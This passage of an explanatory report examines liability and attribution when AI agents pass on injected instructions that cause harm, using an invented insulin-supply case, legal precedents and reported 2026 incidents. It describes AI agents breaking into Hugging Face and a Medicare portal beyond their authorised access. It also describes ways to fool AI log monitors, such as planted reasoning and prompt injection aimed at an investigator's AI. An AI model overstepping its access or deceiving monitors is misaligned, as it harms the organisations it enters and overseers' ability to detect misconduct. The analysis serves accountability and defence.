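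Firms could reduce these risks by keeping their messages private and sharing only a *fingerprint* of each one, a short code that software calculates from the text. If the sender's and recipient's fingerprints match, the message almost certainly did not change in transit. An investigator would then ask only the firms in the chain for the relevant messages. An agent could also use a different identifier with each business partner, and a trusted body could link the identifiers during an investigation. This would protect people from ordinary tracking, but they would have to trust that body, and a government could still misuse the system.

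### How attackers can mislead an investigation

Human attackers can tamper with the answer to each of the three questions. If an attacker uses a stolen account, the log correctly shows which account acted but points to the wrong person. The token used to publish the altered release of Cline was genuine, so checking the token alone would not have revealed a problem. Digital signatures have the same weakness, because they prove only that someone had the signing key.

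An attacker can also rent an agent under a false name. The agent's identifier would lead to the company that hosts it, which might have only an email address and the details of a stolen payment card. Copies of an open-weight model running on hijacked computers don't have to carry an identifier. If networks turned away unidentified agents, attackers would have another reason to steal or rent identified ones.

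*False flags* are clues planted to make someone else look guilty. Aqua warned that the name TeamPCP in the Trivy malware might be one. A name in a program is weak evidence because anyone can copy it. Hackerbot-claw's claim to run on Claude is weak evidence for the same reason. Evidence that is harder to fake, such as control of a server used in an earlier attack, deserves more weight, though a different person may now control the server.

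Using AI to read the logs gives attackers another way to mislead investigators. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. An attacker could deliberately plant similar reasoning in a log, or add a prompt injection for the investigator's AI to read. Investigators can make these tactics less effective by comparing what an agent wrote with records it could not edit, such as the network company's.

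Even a complete technical trace may lead only to a computer that several people could have used. Investigators then need non-technical evidence of who used it, such as payment records, travel records or a witness. Convicting someone of a crime requires more of this evidence than blocking an account does.

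## Who is legally and morally responsible

Once investigators know which people and systems took part in a cascade, a court can decide who is legally responsible for the harm. The law is clearest about the person who planted the instruction, and least settled about cases where one firm's AI agent read what another firm's agent had passed on and then devised a harmful action itself.

Suppose the fraudster in the invented insulin case sends his email from New York. The wholesaler, whose assistant passes the instruction on, and the haulier, whose agent then cancels deliveries, are in California. So is a diabetic patient who is hospitalised because her pharmacy has run out of insulin. US federal criminal law applies to the fraudster, while California law determines whether the patient can recover money from the firms or the developers of their AI. If the firms and the patient were in Germany,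 European Union rules on defective products would also matter.

### The Morris worm and the intent it required

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy before installing another. Other programmers could have blocked it by making their computers falsely answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer answered yes.

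Morris underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer already had a copy. When the computer answered yes, the worm still copied itself one time in seven. Shutting a computer down removed the worm, and he expected each computer to be shut down every week or two. With invented numbers, a computer that answers yes seven times a week gains one extra copy, which the next shutdown clears, but one that answers yes 700 times gains 100 copies and probably crashes. Computers failed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late.

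A jury convicted Morris under a section of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued on appeal that the government also had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected that argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991). An earlier version of the law had required knowledge of both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress put the word "intentionally" only before the access. Morris's sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

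The appeals court that covers California took the same view of a later version of the law in 1996, as Kerr notes in the *NYU Law Review*. Congress has since divided the offence into three, according to whether the defendant caused the damage intentionally, recklessly or with no proven state of mind about the damage. The rule from Morris's case still applies to the third and mildest offence, which generally carries at most a year in prison for a first conviction.

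### Does the fraudster answer for the cancelled deliveries?

A prosecutor would first have to show that the fraudster accessed a computer without authorisation, although he only sent an email to an address open to anyone. Morris similarly argued that he was entitled to send email across the network. The court replied that he had exploited a hole in the mail program to get into other computers, rather than using the program for its intended function. A prosecutor could say the same of an email written to take command of an assistant. The defence would probably cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court interpreted the Act to make liability depend on whether a person was entitled to enter a system, whatever their purpose.

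Causation is harder to establish. Under the Morris decision, a prosecutor need not prove that the defendant wanted the damage, but his conduct must still have caused it. Morris had programmed everything his worm did, though he misjudged how often it would copy itself, whereas the fraudster asked for a payment and the haulier's agent found a different way to act on the request. The case is therefore good authority for punishing an initiator whose program does more of the same harm than he expected, but much weaker authority when the harm originated in somebody else's system.

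The fraudster's email was one cause, because without it the deliveries would have gone ahead. This is also true in the version where he emails two firms and either firm's note would have been enough to stop the deliveries, because both notes resulted from his emails. A court might still ask whether he could have foreseen the injury. He could hardly have predicted the haulier's rule about invalid records, but he chose to interfere with a medical supplier, which carries an obvious risk of a medicine shortage.

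Prosecutors could avoid the problem by charging wire fraud, which covers electronic messages sent as part of a scheme to cheat someone, even if the scheme fails. Navinder Sarao's convictions were likewise for deception, not for causing the 2010 crash. But a conviction may not help the patient, because the fraudster may have no money, so she would probably sue the firms.

### Foreseeable harm and intervening causes

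To win a negligence claim in California, the patient must show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Harm is *foreseeable* if a reasonable person would have recognised a risk of that general kind, even without predicting the exact sequence of events. An *intervening cause* is a later act that contributes to the harm. It releases the earlier party from liability only if a court considers it so independent or extraordinary that it broke the chain of causation.

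Courts can hold someone liable for harm even when another person's later wrongdoing helped cause it. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1983), an allegedly drunk driver hit a man trapped in a telephone booth beside a busy road. The companies responsible for the booth argued that the driver had caused the injury. California's Supreme Court let the claim against them go ahead because a jury could find that a car leaving the road was foreseeable, whatever had made the driver lose control.

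The wholesaler can reasonably argue that the haulier's agent broke the chain of causation. The wholesaler could have foreseen a fraudulent payment, but the haulier had no access to the wholesaler's payments. The wholesaler could not see the haulier's rule about invalid records, and the haulier could have checked before cancelling anything.

The patient could reply that courts usually reserve this effect for free and informed human decisions or for extraordinary natural events. An AI agent is not a legal person, and it acted as its owner had set it up to. She might cite *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), an English case in which a man threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Two people in turn threw it on, and it exploded in a third man's face. The court held the first thrower liable because the two who threw it on had acted instinctively to protect themselves.

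The comparison isn't exact, because the firework didn't change before it went off, while the haulier's agent turned a request for money into a shortage of medicine. But firms buy these agents for their ability to adapt what they read, so a firm that connects one to its partners can expect messages to change along the way. The patient therefore has the better argument where the sender knows what the recipient's agent can do, but the wholesaler does where the harm depends on a rule it had no reason to know about.

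The haulier cannot use the same defence, because its own agent made the cancellation. The model's developer could blame the fraudster's crime, but would struggle to call prompt injection unforeseeable when developers publish research on it. The developer could more plausibly argue that it wasn't careless. If every available model follows some injected instructions, following one doesn't prove that a model was badly designed.

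In the version with two notes, each intermediary could say that the deliveries would have failed even without its own mistake. In such cases, California courts ask whether each party's conduct was a *substantial factor* in the harm, so neither party avoids liability merely because the other's mistake was enough to cause it.

### What California's AB 316 changes

AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The haulier therefore answers for its agent's act and could not defend itself by saying that the agent had made the decision. The law expressly leaves other defences available, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so it does not settle whether the wholesaler should have foreseen the agent's act.

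A patient who wins her claim may still not recover all her losses. In California, a court can order any liable defendant to pay all of the financial losses, such as hospital bills, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose her bills and lost wages come to $100,000 and her suffering to $200,000, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the fraudster, 25% to the haulier and 15% to the wholesaler. If the fraudster has disappeared, the two firms owe her the whole $100,000 but only 40% of the $200,000, so she receives $180,000 of her $300,000.

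### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. If the chain ran through Germany, the patient could claim against the manufacturer of the haulier's agent. The haulier would count as the manufacturer only if it had developed the agent or substantially modified it.

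A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its cybersecurity, its ability to learn and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. These factors suit a cascade, because an agent that is safe alone may be defective in the network its maker sold it for. A third party's contribution to the harm, such as the fraudster's, doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the patient. If the defect is proven, she can recover full compensation from one manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from others.

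The directive also makes it easier for the patient to prove a claim. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

Several limits remain:

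- The directive covers injured people and some of their property, so the 40 pharmacies could not use it to recover lost sales.
- Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the product.
- A manufacturer can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. This could matter for behaviour that appears only in groups of agents, but it would be a poor excuse for an ordinary prompt injection.

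Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by 9 December, so a claimant needs to check the national version. If a government misses that deadline, a claimant generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The directive does little about the haulier's main mistake, which was to let its agent cancel deliveries under a rule nobody had tested. If the haulier had bought the agent ready-made, the patient would have to sue the haulier under ordinary German law and prove fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made that easier by letting courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had led to the AI's output. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it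 saw no prospect of agreement.

These rules do not apply in Britain. The UK law firm Trowers & Hamlins considers an organisation that uses an AI system legally responsible for the risks it creates, even if another company developed the system. The firm advises customers to agree in their contracts who pays when an agent harms someone outside the contract.

### When a state starts the cascade

If intelligence officers had sent the email instead of a fraudster, the victims' government could try to hold the officers' state responsible under international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in 2001. A state is responsible for what its officials do, even when they exceed their orders, but it is responsible for what a private group does only if the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

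The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). American money, weapons and training for the Contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for all of their abuses, because it had not effectively controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. By the same reasoning, supplying a hacking group with an AI agent would probably not make a state responsible for the group's attacks. A state that launches the agent itself has a weaker defense, because the agent is its tool and the officials who launched it were acting for the state, wherever the agent went next.

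A state can also be responsible for failing to act. Under the principle of *due diligence*, it must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about mines in its waters and failed to warn British ships. Governments disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace. If it is, a country whose data centres host a spreading agent could become responsible once somebody tells it about the agent and it does nothing.

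NotPetya shows that these rules may do little for victims. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It copied itself from computer to computer and scrambled their data with no practical way to recover it. It spread beyond Ukraine to the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and firms in Russia itself. In February 2018 the United States, Britain and other governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility. American prosecutors charged six Russian intelligence officers in 2020, but neither the accusations nor the charges made Russia pay for the damage.

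The companies turned to their insurers instead. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, and its insurers cited an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by governments. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, holding that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack through commercial accounting software, whoever was behind it. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024. In 2022 the food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute over a $100 million claim.

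Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude certain severe state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. Suing the state is rarely an alternative. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court held that Ethiopia was immune from a claim that it had spied on a man's computer in Maryland, because the wrong had not taken place entirely within the United States. The victim of a state-launched cascade may therefore be unable to recover losses from either an insurer or the state.

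### What authorities have done about the 2026 incidents

The official responses to the incidents of 2026 concern AI developers whose agents broke into other organisations, although no one had started them with malicious intent. These responses test whether a company is responsible for what its agents devised, but they do not directly decide what happens when someone starts a cascade on purpose.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, brought the first case over the Hugging Face intrusion. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September under the state's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. It wants a court order against unauthorised access and risky development practices. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging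 Face* reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Morris intended to enter other people's computers, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended to enter Hugging Face's. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The Morris rule can't make up for the missing evidence of intent to access, because it removes only the need to prove intent to cause damage. AB 316 may not help either, since preventing OpenAI from blaming its agents does not prove what its employees knew.

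LASST also has to show that it lost something, and it cites the staff time it diverted to the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Hugging Face would have a more obvious loss, but it is not involved in the suit, as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under a legal theory that does not require anyone to have intended the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were misleading and that its practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference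 with the public's rights.

The warnings in May and June that OpenAI failed to act on are part of the evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA* also reports an allegation that OpenAI did not monitor its agents' written reasoning live during training, although it did so for models its employees used. Another allegation is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had made only 27 such incidents public. The state wants a court order, repayment of gains and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

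Two other cases seek to restrict AI development itself. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. On 12 November, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at several companies, including a false report that an AI agent sent to Philadelphia's police.

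The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is still gathering evidence. A spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports that the subpoenas are dated 14 October and also seek marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC may therefore be comparing what the companies promised with what happened. This could lead to a penalty without settling who is liable to the organisations that the companies' agents entered.

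Australia is considering new criminal penalties for AI companies that break the rules. In June an OpenAI agent collecting public health data gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it on 10 September by emailing a general government address. Officials then took several days to pass the message to Australia's cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October.

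HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. The police, more narrowly, said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, so it is hard to apply when only the agent decided to break in.

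On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government did not release the findings behind them. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. The offence would punish the lack of precautions, so it would not require proof of a guilty mind. The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. None of these accounts reports a criminal charge, a judgment or a settlement over the break-ins.

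### Blame for what nobody predicted

A court can order a company to pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot predict, so blaming either would be unfair, and the machine cannot take the blame. The agents in the insulin case did not change their parameters, but much of the argument still applies because nobody at the haulier saw the message or chose the response.

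The *problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980, is different. Several people could have understood and controlled their own contributions, but each contribution seems too small to deserve blame for the result. One employee let the wholesaler's assistant write to customers, another wrote the haulier's rule about records, and a manager approved it without testing. Their number does not excuse them, just as someone who ignores a fire alarm does not become only a third as careless when two other people ignore it too.

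One reply to Matthias is that people can be answerable for releasing something they know they cannot predict. Someone who lets a tiger out in a town is reckless partly because they cannot know whom it will attack. The haulier knew its agent would act on messages nobody had read, and could have delayed large cancellations. The reply is less convincing if the danger appears only when agents interact and no reasonable test would have revealed it. Blaming a firm in that position would be unfair, but the firm may still owe the patient help and compensation, much as a careful driver who injures a child may feel bound to help.

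It is also unclear how much the fraudster's blame should depend on luck. Suppose another fraudster sends the same email to a firm whose filter stops it. Both made the same choice, but only the first put a patient in hospital. If blame depends only on what people choose, the two are equally bad, and the extra punishment that courts often give for serious harm partly punishes bad luck. Another view is that anyone who does wrong accepts the risk of its consequences. That view fits the Morris decision, and it is more persuasive when the initiator could see what sort of danger he was creating.

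*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) divides crime involving groups of AI agents into two kinds. In "maliciously aligned" systems, people build or deploy agents to commit crimes, so responsibility is direct and the outcome is relatively predictable. In "unplanned emergent deviance", agents built for legitimate purposes produce unlawful results through their interactions, and responsibility is indirect and spread out.

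The insulin case has features of both the malicious and the emergent categories. The initiator is a criminal, but every agent in the chain belongs to a legitimate firm, and nobody planned the harm. Campedelli's first category does include a single malicious agent that spreads bad behaviour through a wider network, but the wholesaler's assistant was deceived, not built for crime. Classifying the whole event as malicious would let the haulier blame the fraudster, while classifying it as emergent would let the fraudster blame the haulier's agent. It is better to classify each step separately, so that the fraudster is responsible for the deception and the dangers it created, and each firm is responsible for the powers it gave its agent.

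### Strict liability, shared liability, insurance and logs

Proposals for dealing with these cases differ mainly in who pays when the initiator cannot.

| Proposal | How it would work in the insulin case | Main weakness in a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The haulier or the agent's manufacturer pays without proof of carelessness | A careful firm may pay for harm it could not prevent |
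| Shared liability | Each party pays according to its part in the harm | Shares are hard to prove, and the fraudster's may go unpaid |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer pays if the responsible firm cannot | One cascade can hit many insured firms at once |
| Duties to log | Each firm keeps records that show what its agent received and did | Records do not compensate anyone by themselves |

How liability is divided affects whether firms take precautions. Suppose delaying large cancellations would cost a haulier $40,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 million harm from 1% to 0.4%. The delay would prevent an average of $60,000 of harm a year, which is more than it costs. A haulier liable for all of the harm would adopt it, but one that expected to pay a quarter would save only $15,000 a year and might not. Joint liability restores some of the incentive, because the haulier may have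 to pay the shares of parties who cannot.

Strict liability also works badly against a firm with little money. If the haulier could lose at most $1 million before going bankrupt, the delay would save it only $6,000 a year. An insurer that had to pay the full $10 million would have reason to charge $60,000 less for a haulier that used the delay.

Insurance depends on losses not all happening at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, insurers expect about ten claims a year and almost never more than 25. If one cascade hits every firm, there may be no claims for decades and then $10 billion in claims at once. The United States handles a similar problem with nuclear power plants by requiring operators to carry private insurance and to contribute to a common fund after a major accident. A similar scheme could work for large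 AI companies, but small firms' contributions would be harder to set because nobody has reliable figures for their risk.

Logging duties help with all of these schemes, because even strict liability requires proof that a particular agent caused the harm. The EU's AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months once those rules apply, but an ordinary delivery agent might not count as high-risk. Courts could encourage wider record-keeping by presuming that a firm's missing records would have counted against it, unless the firm proves otherwise. This presumption should not apply to records an attacker destroyed, or the fraudster could shift the blame to the haulier by wiping its logs.

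A duty to report incidents can discourage companies from reporting if their reports expose them to liability. Every incident that a developer publishes makes the next one more foreseeable, and lawyers can quote the report in court. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of an incident, and that they would welcome a reporting law. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. That protection is reasonable for fines, but it should not reduce compensation, because a prompt report to a regulator does nothing for the person the company harmed.

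For physical injuries, it is probably best to hold the firm that gives an agent power to act strictly liable, and to require it to carry insurance if the agent could hurt people. That firm can restrict the agent before anything goes wrong, and the injured person can usually find it. It should be able to recover part of the cost from a developer that sold it a defective agent or a partner that carelessly passed on the instruction. The case for strict liability is weaker for purely financial losses, because one cascade could delay thousands of businesses, and making a small haulier pay for all their losses would bankrupt it and leave most of them uncompensated.
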